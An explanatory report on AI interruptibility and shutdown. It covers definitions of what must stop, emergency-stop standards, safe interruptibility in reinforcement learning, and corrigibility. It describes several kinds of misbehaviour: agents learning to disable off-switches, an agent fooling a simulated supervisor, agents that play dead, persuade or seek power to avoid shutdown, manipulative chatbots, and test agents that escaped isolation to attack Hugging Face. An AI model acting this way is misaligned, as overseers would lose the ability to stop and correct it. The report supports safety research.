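# When an AI system can be stopped: definitions of interruptibility, shutdown and control points

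## What has to stop, and what counts as stopped

Interruptibility means that people can halt, pause or redirect a system while it is running. A lathe is a single object that stops when its power is cut, but an AI system is usually a collection of files, running programs, rented computers and accounts on other people's services, and switching off one of these may leave the rest working. Lawmakers and developers nonetheless speak of "the" off-switch, kill switch or stop button, as though it were obvious what it would turn off. An off-switch, broadly, is any mechanism meant to stop a system, such as a button, a software command or a function on a chip. Anyone who writes a definition, or judges whether a system meets one, must first settle what has to stop and what condition it has to be in afterwards.

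### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Training produces the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output for each input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Compute means the chips used to train and run models, and the data centres that house them. The most important chips are accelerators, which specialise in this work. Each running copy of a model is called an instance, and a single file of weights can be used to start any number of instances.

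A model on its own only produces output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting escalators, chemical plants, trains and now AI, gives the example of an e-mail. The model outputs a request to send it, and whether it is sent depends on the program that holds the mail account. This surrounding program is ordinary software that runs the model, holds its credentials (the passwords and digital keys to other services) and carries out the actions the output calls for. The model and program together make an agent. An agent may start or build other agents, called subagents, which can keep running without it.

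Perez concludes that because the program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it whatever the model outputs. Someone can revoke a credential, close an account or sever a connection. That seems right for a single program, but deployed systems, as Perez grants, divide the role among several. One program runs the model and passes on its output, others link it to its tools, and the outside services they reach are programs too. Stopping one may not stop the others. If an agent can run commands on the machine that hosts it, its output may also alter the surrounding program, which is supposed to be outside the model's control.

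Suppose a firm runs 200 instances of an agent that maintains software for its customers. The instances run on rented accelerators at two sites. The model's weights take up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Each instance holds credentials for customers' code and servers, and can leave a script on a server for the server's ordinary scheduler to run later, for example at two in the morning.

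### What an order to stop can refer to

An engineer at the firm notices that an instance assigned to clear out old log files is deleting files that a customer needs. She gives the order to stop. The order could mean at least six things.

| The order refers to | What halts | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The clearing-out of log files | The instance, which takes the next task from its queue with the same credentials, and the other 199 |
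| The instance | One running copy | 199 instances, plus the subagents and scheduled jobs of the halted one |
| All instances | Every running copy that the firm knows of, at both sites | Subagents on other machines, scheduled jobs, and any program that restarts instances when they crash |
| Instances, subagents and scheduled jobs | Everything that acts for the system | Effects already under way; the weights stay in storage, ready for a restart |
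| Every copy of the weights | Future starts | Instances that have already loaded the weights into memory |
| Effects already set going | The spread of the damage | Possibly the whole system, if someone blocks the effects only where they arrive |

The scheduled jobs are the easiest item to overlook because they run even when no model is running. If the firm stops all 200 instances at eight in the evening, the timer still starts the script at two in the morning, and the script deletes another directory. Under a definition that counts only running models, the firm could claim that it had shut the system down at eight. Shutdown should therefore mean a stop after which the system, including its copies and any agents it started, no longer acts until someone restarts it, and a job that the agent scheduled has to count as the system acting.

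Deleting the weights is a rather weak way to stop an AI system, though it sounds like the most drastic of the six. A running instance uses the copy of the weights in its accelerators' memory, so it keeps running after someone erases the file on disk. The firm would also have to know where every copy is, including any that an employee or intruder has taken on a drive. Complete deletion prevents a restart, but shutdown in the sense above does not require deletion, since "until someone restarts it" presupposes that something survives to be restarted.

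Effects differ in that the people who can stop them may have no control over the system. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face was in no position to order the agents shut down when it stopped the intrusion, because it did not know whose they were.

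Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji warn policymakers in *AI Kill Switches* that the broader an intervention is, the more disruption it may cause. Halting all of the firm's 200 instances over one bad deletion, for example, also halts the 199 that are fixing other customers' security holes. But the instances are copies, so if the fault lies in the weights, they all have it. Evidence against one is therefore some evidence against all, though less if the fault came from an odd instruction that only that instance received. Sometimes a narrow stop isn't possible. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

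### Degrees of stopping

After picking the object, the engineer must also choose what to do to it. She can throttle the instance, for example by capping it at ten file operations an hour. She can pause it, which halts its activity but preserves its working memory, credentials and file locks. She can redirect it with a new instruction to leave customers' files alone. She can terminate it, which ends the process and loses any unsaved working memory. The most extreme option is to delete the weights.

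Developers have begun to arrange such measures in order of severity. In the companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to provide graduated measures, from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination. They cite IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, whose "containment ladder" first limits the rate of tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases uses a kill switch from which the agent does not recover.

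Redirection differs from throttling, pausing and terminating, which act on the surrounding program or the hardware and work whatever the model outputs. A redirection is more text for the model to process. It is often the most useful measure because the work continues. Bengio and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent whose users can change its approach in the middle of a task. But if the fault is in how the model responds to instructions, another instruction is unlikely to fix it. A definition that counts redirection as a form of stopping should specify that redirection alone is not enough.

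A smaller worry is that a paused instance, though as inactive as a terminated one, can start acting again within a second. The definition should therefore specify who or what may resume it.

### What engineers ask of an emergency stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function* (2015), usually known as ISO 13850, defines what counts as stopped for machinery. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, and hazardous movement must then stop without further intervention and without creating additional hazards. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, without disabling other protection such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. After it is triggered, no start command can affect the stopped operations until a person deliberately resets the device, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

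A command that only kills all 200 instances does not meet this standard if a program at either site restarts instances that crash. The stop would last until the next automatic check, perhaps a few seconds, and the instances would then restart without a person resetting anything.

ISO 13850 also requires designers to ensure that a person can decide to press the button without considering what will follow, which is probably its hardest requirement to meet for AI. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest questions for anyone about to order an AI shutdown: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. These questions are sensible for their intended users, officials dealing with an incident that may span several companies. But a machine operator should never have to think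 about them before pressing the button, so for the firm's own off-switch, somebody has to answer them at the design stage.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), or IEC 60204-1, is the companion standard for a machine's electrical equipment. Engineers take from it three stop categories, which differ in when the power goes:

- **Category 0:** the power to the actuators (motors and other parts that produce motion) goes at once, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled.
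- **Category 1:** the machine makes a controlled stop under power, and the power goes afterwards.
- **Category 2:** the machine makes a controlled stop and the power stays on.

Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines different ways to stop a robot arm. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path and loses power only once it is still. *Stop Category*, a reference page from the component maker wenglor, reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode, not emergencies. According to the manual of another manufacturer, JVL, the choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

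The categories can be applied directly to AI systems, though the fit may be imperfect. Cutting the electricity to the firm's accelerators would be category 0. Letting each instance complete or undo its current step, then ending the process and withdrawing its credentials, would be category 1. A pause with everything still loaded would be category 2, and so unsuitable for an emergency.

The analogy is useful but fails in one respect. IEC 60204-1 concerns power to the actuators, and cutting it removes the machine's means of doing harm. For the agent, the actuators correspond to customers' servers, which draw their electricity elsewhere, so the script still runs at two in the morning even if the accelerators at both sites are off. Cutting the model's own power is closer to removing the machine's operator while the motor runs. The equivalent of cutting power to the actuators is revoking the credentials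 and removing the scheduled jobs.

### Why the state after the halt matters

Perez uses the process plant to explain why stop categories other than category 0, the quickest, are needed. In such a plant, an abrupt stop can cause the release of dangerous material that it was meant to prevent. Chemicals that give off heat as they react keep reacting when the electricity fails, but the pumps that cool them stop. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Perez contrasts this with the escalator, where stopping is generally safe and any passer-by may press the button, though a sudden halt can still injure riders. On a railway, halting one train affects the others on the network.

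Under ISO 13850, a stop may follow a predetermined shutdown sequence, and auxiliary equipment such as brakes or the magnetic chucks that grip a workpiece may have to keep operating. The standard does not apply to machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce.

Stopping an AI agent can leave damage under way, as shutting down a hot reactor can. Suppose an engineer kills an agent halfway through moving a customer's database to a new format. Half the records are now in the old format and half in the new, and the customer's application, which is still running, keeps writing to both. The damage grows because the agent stopped at that moment. The definition should therefore include "safe state", meaning a condition in which the system has halted and the halt itself causes no further harm. The EU's AI Act uses the phrase in its provision on stop buttons but doesn't settle what counts as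 a safe state.

Good design can prevent some of this trouble. Database engineers have long grouped changes into operations that either happen completely or do not happen at all. If all the agent's changes went through such operations, the engineer could safely cut it off at any instant without leaving a change half made. How easily the firm can safely stop its agent therefore depends partly on how it arranged the agent's work beforehand. This method does not cover an agent whose task spans several companies' systems, or one that operates a physical process.

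### Whether the standard on AI control defines these terms

The international specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), lists 31 terms of its own and takes others from two earlier standards. Stop, pause, shutdown and interruption are not among the 31. Under its more general framework, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to a controller (a human or another external agent) and can accept and execute instructions that change that state. A stop would be one of many such changes.

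It does usefully define a control point as a part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control. This may be a function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. For stopping a system, the relevant control points are the places in its software, network, hardware or power supply where someone can halt all or part of it.

The ISO/IEC definition of a safe state fits less well. It describes a state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A system in full operation can meet that definition, so it does not describe being stopped. A halted system may fail to meet it for minor reasons, such as a customer waiting an extra day for a patch. Taken literally, the definition would mean that hardly any useful system could halt safely. The narrower wording above, which requires that the halt cause no further *harm*, seems better for this purpose.

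TS 8200 counts uncertain states as unsafe. If the firm loses contact with one of its sites and cannot tell whether the instances there have halted, it must not assume that they have. TS 8200 also defines a system as "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible control instructions. It lists communication failure as one cause. If an engineer isolates a site by cutting its network link, the instances there can no longer touch customers' servers, as she intended. But they may still be running, and her command to terminate them cannot reach the site unless she has kept a separate channel open.

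### The Singapore definition

The closest thing to an agreed definition for agents comes from the Singapore Consensus, the product of a May 2026 meeting of AI developers, government safety institutes, academics and civil society. Interruptibility is the eighth of the ten principles in its companion report. Bengio and colleagues define it to mean that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so.

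The clause on tampering is the strongest part. It sets a requirement for how people build the system, so an agent that merely happens to leave the switch alone does not meet it. Bengio and colleagues accordingly want shutdown mechanisms to operate outside the agent's "reasoning loop", as privileges of the system around it. They cite Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The guidance recommends running kill switches on a separate control plane, for instance in the infrastructure, where the agent cannot interfere with them. Huawei's policy for its HarmonyOS operating system, a more everyday example, forbids an agent to disable the "back" key or the function that ends a process.

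"Safely" and "at any point" can conflict. Halfway through the database migration, stopping immediately may be unsafe, and stopping safely may take four minutes. A drafter would do better to require separately that people can *order* a stop at any point and that the system reaches a safe state within a stated time.

The definition also covers "an AI agent's actions", but it doesn't specify whether these include the actions of copies and subagents. The fullest list of what has to end is elsewhere in the same report, under future work on retiring agents: revoking credentials, terminating subagents and background tasks, releasing cloud and network resources, and preserving audit evidence. That list is closer than the principle to what the firm's engineer needs at eight in the evening. Bengio and colleagues observe that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals, yet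 they state that the controls they survey address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. This scope excludes an agent that works exactly as its makers engineered it and effectively pursues the wrong goal, although a tamper-proof switch would matter most against such an agent.

### Whether stopping includes undoing

"Reverse" differs from the other three verbs in the Singapore definition, but there are good reasons for wanting it. The customer cares about the deleted files, and halting the agent does not bring them back. Bengio and colleagues cite a framework in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI say that the ability to stop an agent is insufficient without mechanisms to reverse its impact. They also cite a review in which Google Cloud calls for "undo stacks", bundles of actions that someone can reverse as one unit.

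However, including reversal in the definition of *stopped* causes problems. Some actions can't be reversed. Nobody can unsend an e-mail, or recall a published password from the people who have read it, so a system that had sent one e-mail could never count as stopped. Reversal also requires further activity. Some program has to restore the files using valid credentials, and the restoration may fail if the engineer has just revoked them all. If the agent does the restoring, it has not stopped. A hasty rollback may also overwrite evidence of what went wrong. Finally, the duty to reverse the actions may fall on someone else. Bengio and colleagues assign it to whoever controls the execution environment, which may be the firm that deploys the agent, the platform that hosts it, or both.

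ISO 13850's approach seems roughly right here. It allows an emergency stop to include reversing a motion where that reduces the risk, but leaves the design of such functions out of scope. If an AI system is stopped partway through a database migration, the migration has to be completed or rolled back before the halt is harmless, so requiring a safe state already covers that rollback if it is needed. Restoring what the agent had finished destroying is a separate requirement and should have its own clause, deadline and responsible party.

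Whether the firm can stop its agent depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not answer the others. The first is whether a working off-switch exists. Often it does not. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained. For agentic systems where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity. The second question is whether the system leaves the off-switch alone, even when its output could disable the switch. The third is whether using the switch halts everything that matters in time, including the subagents and the script set for two in the morning.

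## Requiring that interruptions do not change what a system learns

A system that learns from experience may learn to avoid its off-switch because it loses reward each time someone presses it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, gave the first formal definition meant to exclude this. They call a learning agent safely interruptible if it learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. An agent may seek interruption if it expects to lose reward by continuing.

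### How an interruption changes the lesson

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The algorithm treats rewards lost because someone pressed a button the same as any other lost rewards.

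Orseau and Armstrong use a warehouse robot to illustrate the problem. The robot earns 0.6 for each step spent sorting boxes indoors, nothing for the step it takes to go outside, and 1 for each step spent carrying boxes, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, which earns 0. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the robot keeps carrying boxes outdoors until someone brings it in. If nobody interrupts, going out is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and sorting forever is worth 6. If someone interrupts half of all steps outdoors, always going back out is worth only about 3.1, so a robot that maximises the reward it actually gets will stay in and sort. The owner never wanted this, but the interruptions effectively changed the task, even though the reward function was correct.

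### The interruption scheme

If a shutdown is an event in the environment, like a locked door, a good learner should plan around it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, so that a robot made to go indoors, for example, appears to have chosen to go there.

Their scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I, takes the history of actions and observations so far, h, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should start. It might return 1 after a signal from the operator's remote control. The sequence θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability that the interruption takes effect at step t. The interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, supplies the actions in the meantime, such as standing still or going indoors. An agent whose own policy is π then takes action a with probability

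θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h).

Both I and θₜ are part of the agent. They describe only how likely a button press is to take effect, not how often people press the button.

### The definition, and why it concerns the limit

Let πᵒᵖᵗ be the policy that would earn the most in a given environment if nobody ever interrupted, and let V(π, h) be the expected discounted reward from following π without interruption after history h. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θₜ rising to 1 such that, with probability 1,

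V(πᵒᵖᵗ, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞,

where hₜ is the history that the agent produces while people are interrupting it. This has to hold in every environment of the class under study. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over all steps so far shrink to zero.

In other words, if interruptions stopped today, the agent would eventually act as well as one that had never been interrupted, no matter how many interruptions it had experienced. Orseau and Armstrong include "eventually" because a learner's early policy is poor with or without interruptions. It only makes sense to ask whether a bias remains after the agent has had enough experience.

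However, the definition doesn't constrain behaviour at any particular time. A robot could avoid its button for a million steps and still satisfy it. Because no finite log can prove or disprove compliance, anyone judging a real system has to examine its learning algorithm instead.

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that the best performance achievable under interruptions is the wrong thing to require. The best policy for an agent subject to interruption never enters the state where the interruptions happen, and achieves a value of 1.8. A value of 2 is available without interruptions, and the gap of 0.2 is permanent.

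### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms. Each keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Sarsa makes the update

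Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Without interruptions, both arrive at the best policy.

Suppose the robot's table holds the correct values for uninterrupted work. Outdoors, carrying is worth 10 and going in is worth 8.1; indoors, going out is worth 9 and sorting is worth 8.7. The robot goes out, and an interruption immediately sends it back in. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the robot did, so its target for going out is still 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa uses the value of the next action the robot took, so its target is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Without an interruption, both targets are 9. Sarsa's target therefore averages about 8.15, below the 8.7 for sorting, and the robot starts to prefer staying in. Because it now goes out less, the other estimates also fall until they settle at the values below.

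| Algorithm, with interruptions at half of all steps outdoors | Going out | Sorting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9.0 | 8.7 | Goes out |
| Sarsa | 5.2 | 6.0 | Stays in |
| Safe Sarsa | 9.0 | 8.7 | Goes out |

Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action used in the update, a′, from the agent's own policy, π, rather than using the action that the interruption forced. The interruption is therefore left out of the update. Safe Sarsa changes only the update, so the robot still goes indoors when someone interrupts it.

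The program must also record the action that was executed, not the one the agent proposed. If it logged the forced return as an attempt to carry a box that earned nothing, Q-learning would lower its estimate for carrying, and the interruption would change what it learned. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem in a test where an agent crosses a small grid to a goal. One tile on the way halts the agent half the time until the episode ends, and a button off the direct path disables the halting. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning that uses a neural network, did not press the button, but only after a small change to the code made it learn from the executed action instead of the proposed one. A2C, a policy gradient method that adjusts its policy directly towards whatever earned more reward, learned to press the button.

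Leike and colleagues explained such differences by whether an algorithm can learn about one policy while following another, as Q-learning does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that they depend instead on the quantity the algorithm optimises in the long run. A version of Sarsa with essentially the repair above learns only about the policy it is following, yet it converges to the same result as Q-learning. Evolution strategies, which vary the whole policy and keep whatever gets the most reward, learned to disable the off-switch. In another of the paper's tests, a supervisor simulated the agent first and aborted the real run if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real run.

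Langlois and Everitt also found a drawback. In a grid where drinking whisky makes the agent's later moves erratic, the algorithms that left the off-switch alone drank the whisky, and those that disabled the switch did not. An algorithm that ignores forced actions also ignores damage to the agent, unless the designer models the two differently.

### The exploration conditions

These results hold only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Suppose the robot can see whether it is raining, and every press in the rain takes effect. The robot then never carries a box in the rain, so it cannot learn what that would be worth. This is why θₜ can approach 1 but must not reach it.

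Orseau and Armstrong require the agent's own policy to become greedy in the limit, meaning that its rate of random exploration, ε, falls to zero, while the agent, interruptions included, still takes every action in every state infinitely often. One sufficient choice, for a state that the agent has visited n times, is

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, with c and c′ above 0 and at most 1.

With m actions available, the agent then has at least a cc′/(mn) chance of trying any particular one on its nth visit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the agent keeps trying every action. If ε and 1 − θ each fell as fast as 1/n, the corresponding sum would be finite and the guarantee would fail.

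This condition is awkward for an off-switch. With c′ = 1, a press has a one in ten chance of having no effect on the hundredth visit to a state, and a one in a hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. Holding the button down gives the interruption a new chance to take effect at every step, and a smaller c′ makes failures rarer but slows learning. Still, a stop designed to fail at random is hard to reconcile with the rule for machinery that an emergency stop must override everything else at all times. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

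The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also require finitely many states, bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink suitably, and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The software-maintenance agent violates the last condition if it deletes the only copy of a customer's file, because it cannot return to a state in which the file exists.

### When several agents learn together

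El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can learn from one another's interruptions. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Each car is rewarded for speed and penalized for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob never touches his controls, but his car learns to accept the small penalty and tailgate because that stops Adam from braking. If it then snows, Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it with Bob's car so close.

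The 2016 definition doesn't carry over to this case because it compares the agent with the best policy, and what is best for one car depends on what the other does. Several agents learning together may also never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of each update, with two conditions that must hold for any initiation function and interruption policy. First, there must be a sequence θₜ rising to 1 under which the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often. Second, given the agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible next table must not depend on θ.

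Agents that see everyone's actions meet this condition if they use an update like that of Q-learning, but agents that learn independently and see only their own actions do not. For example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Agent B currently prefers 1 but chooses at random on a fifth of steps, so it plays 0 on one step in ten. When agent A plays 0, it therefore has a one in ten chance of a reward. If interruptions force B to play 1 on nine steps out of ten, that chance drops to one in a hundred. A isn't told about the interruptions, so it learns that 0 is a worse choice than before.

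The remedy is a signal after each step that tells every agent whether any agent was interrupted, so that all of them can discard the step if so. Discarding steps is risky because if interruptions happened only on arrival in one particular state, deleting those steps would make that state look unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this problem because interruptions in their model depend on the current state, not on the outcome of the action. They concede that interruptions still cause the agents to update some entries more often than others, which may affect which of several possible equilibria the group reaches.

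### What the definition leaves out

The scheme assumes a working stop button, meaning the power to replace the agent's policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues remark that installing a kill switch is no technical challenge, which is fair for a simulated robot but less so for the firm's 200 instances and their scheduled jobs. The definition also doesn't require an interruption to leave the system in a safe state, because it has to hold for *any* interruption policy, including one that abandons a database migration halfway.

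An agent that has never been stopped may also work out that it could be. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it wouldn't affect a system that pursues a future outcome and realises it has to keep running to achieve it. He adds that a system able to reflect on its own code would have no reason to keep the part that makes it interruptible. He regards interruptibility as one piece of corrigibility, the disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by the people in charge.

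Orseau and Armstrong have a partial reply. They prove that a modified version of an ideal planning agent, which no computer could run, meets the weaker form of their definition in every deterministic computable environment. When it isn't exploring, that agent follows the plan that would be best if nobody interrupted it. The proof shows that a powerful planner can plan as if it won't be interrupted, but it leaves open whether a system that has read about its own off-switch would keep doing so.

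Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe how the blind spot might fail. An agent that plans as though its button did nothing will not spend resources on protecting the button. But if it learns that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap the agent if it didn't, it may "play dead" when someone presses the button. Playing dead reduces its reward, so the agent may then use persuasion or seek power to avoid having to do so. Their own design hands control to a trusted "mentor" policy whenever the agent's predicted reward falls too low, as it tends to in unfamiliar situations. They expect this internal trigger to be more robust, but the agent is not computable and they report no experiments.

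They also acknowledge that their agent might build a successor without the safeguard, which the mentor may be unable to stop. The 2016 definition has the same gap because it covers only interruptions that replace one agent's actions. A copy on another machine, or the script set for two in the morning, counts as part of the environment, so the agent can satisfy the definition while either one still runs.

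A planned stop calls for nearly the opposite property. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. This agent should prepare for the interruption, for instance by not starting a migration at 1:55, whereas a safely interruptible agent acts as though the interruption will never come. They suggest that planned interruptions may need a completely different solution.

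### Agents whose weights are fixed

Most language-model agents don't learn in this sense while in use. Their weights stay the same, so stopping an instance cannot change the model. Orseau and Armstrong observe that one could train an agent first and then interrupt the finished policy, and that the real issue arises when the agent keeps learning. During use, the firm's 200 instances therefore trivially meet the requirement that interruptions leave learning unchanged, but this is no evidence that an instance will not interfere with its off-switch.

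Recent work on "interruptible" language models mostly tests how well they handle interruptions during a task, rather than what they learn from being stopped. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) examines how models cope with interruptions and new information while still working on an answer, and reports that they sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web-browsing agents whose user revises the request partway through. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the revision came late, while smaller ones did best when it came early.

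Interruptions can still influence a model whose weights are fixed, through its input. If an instance keeps notes between tasks and the notes record that someone halted it whenever it touched the billing server, its later output may change. Whether it then avoids the server or avoids being halted is an empirical question that the 2016 proofs don't cover.

The definition applies more directly to training. Developers commonly train language models with policy gradient methods. Orseau and Armstrong left the question open for these methods, and one of them, A2C, learned to press the button. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites 2023 questionnaire results in which models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed more desire to avoid shutdown, but these results do not show that interruptions in training were the cause.

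If the firm trains its next model on logs from the 200 instances, it has to score every episode that an engineer cut short. Scoring such an episode as a failed task penalises whatever led to the stop, which may be deleting a customer's files or doing so where the engineer could see it. Dropping all these episodes would bias the data in another way, since they are the ones in which something went wrong. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes continuing an interrupted episode in simulation, so that the agent goes on collecting reward as if nobody had stopped it. That is feasible for a robot in a grid, but a customer's live servers would be much harder to simulate. A requirement that interruptions do not change what a system learns should therefore oblige the developer to document how interrupted episodes enter the training data and what reward they receive.

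## Requiring that a system shut down when told to

A safely interruptible agent may still plan around a stop that it foresees. Nearly any task gives it a reason to avoid being stopped because, in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*). Several researchers have therefore tried to define how an agent should treat its off-switch, and to find preferences that would make it behave that way. Here, an agent prefers one outcome to another if it reliably chooses the first over the second. Its utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent picks the action with the highest expected number.

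### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, although a rational agent has a default incentive to resist. They give four criteria. A corrigible agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
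3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, which must be corrigible too.

These criteria require much more than obedience. Suppose one of the firm's 200 instances halts as soon as the engineer tells it to. It still fails the third criterion if its logs had shown for a week that the stop command no longer reached the second site and it didn't report this, and it fails the fourth if it left a script to run at two in the morning.

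Soares and colleagues examined several utility functions meant to produce the shutdown part of this behaviour and concluded that none met all their requirements. Later writers divide the requirements differently. Nayebi (2026), for example, restates them as five, starting with a willingness to shut down when someone presses the button. A contract that requires only a "corrigible" system is therefore ambiguous, and should list the criteria the system must meet.

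### Utility indifference

One early proposal, utility indifference, pays the agent for what it loses by being stopped. The agent receives its normal reward, Rᴺ, if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives a reward for shutting down, Rˢ, plus a compensation

f = E[Rᴺ | not pressed] − E[Rˢ | pressed],

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose that an instance expects 10 from carrying on and 1 from shutting down properly. The compensation is 9, so it expects 10 either way and gains nothing by blocking the button or pressing it.

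The instance also gains nothing from a working button. If repairing the switch reduces its work by 0.1, it expects 9.9 with the repair and 10 without it, so it leaves the switch broken. If it could use a part of the switch elsewhere, it would take the part. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, explain that until the button is pressed, the agent effectively plans as though no shutdown order could come. It has no incentive to preserve equipment that matters only during shutdown, to make sure people give the right order, or to avoid building subagents that ignore orders.

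A variant called causal indifference fixes part of this. The agent plans for two cases, one with a stop order and one without, and treats their weights as unaffected by its actions. Building a subagent that ignores orders would count against the agent in the case with a stop order, so it has a reason not to build one. It still has no reason to keep the human informed. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulating the operator earns the agent slightly more reward. Under both kinds of indifference, the agent manipulates her and then obeys whatever she says. She sometimes doesn't ask for a shutdown she would have wanted, and her average outcome is −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down would have given her 0.

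### Shutdown instructability

Obedience alone is therefore too weak, because an agent can obey every order and still influence which orders people give. Carey and Everitt model this as a sequence of events:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

The agent makes a first decision, D₁, which may affect the human. She then requests a shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't (H = 1). The agent's second decision, D₂, is how to respond. S is 0 if the system has shut down. U is the value of the outcome to her, where 0 is neutral.

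S is separate from D₂ because S covers the system and any subagents. If an instance ends its own process when told to, but a script it scheduled still runs later, the instance has decided to comply but the system has not shut down.

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the request is set to "shut down" whether or not she would have made it herself.
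- Vigilance: if E[U | i] < E[U₍S=0₎ | i], then H = 0. Here i is the information she has, and U₍S=0₎ is the value to her if the system shuts down. She must request a shutdown whenever, on that information, she should expect to be better off with one. The agent has to ensure that this holds with probability 1.
- Caution: E[U₍S=0₎] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down must not be expected to leave her below the neutral level.

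The paper's running example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Suppose that half its users value the conversation at 1 and the other half at −1, and that stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate anyone and obeys every request keeps talking to the first group and stops for the second, which gives an average value of 1/2 per user.

If the chatbot opens a new window after a user tells it to stop, it fails the obedience requirement. If it obeys all requests but talks unhappy users out of making them, it fails vigilance, and the average falls to 0. It could also take over a user's medication reminders until he can't safely do without it, and he might then be right not to ask for a shutdown. Caution rules this out, as well as an instance that arranges a database migration so that stopping it at any point would ruin the customer.

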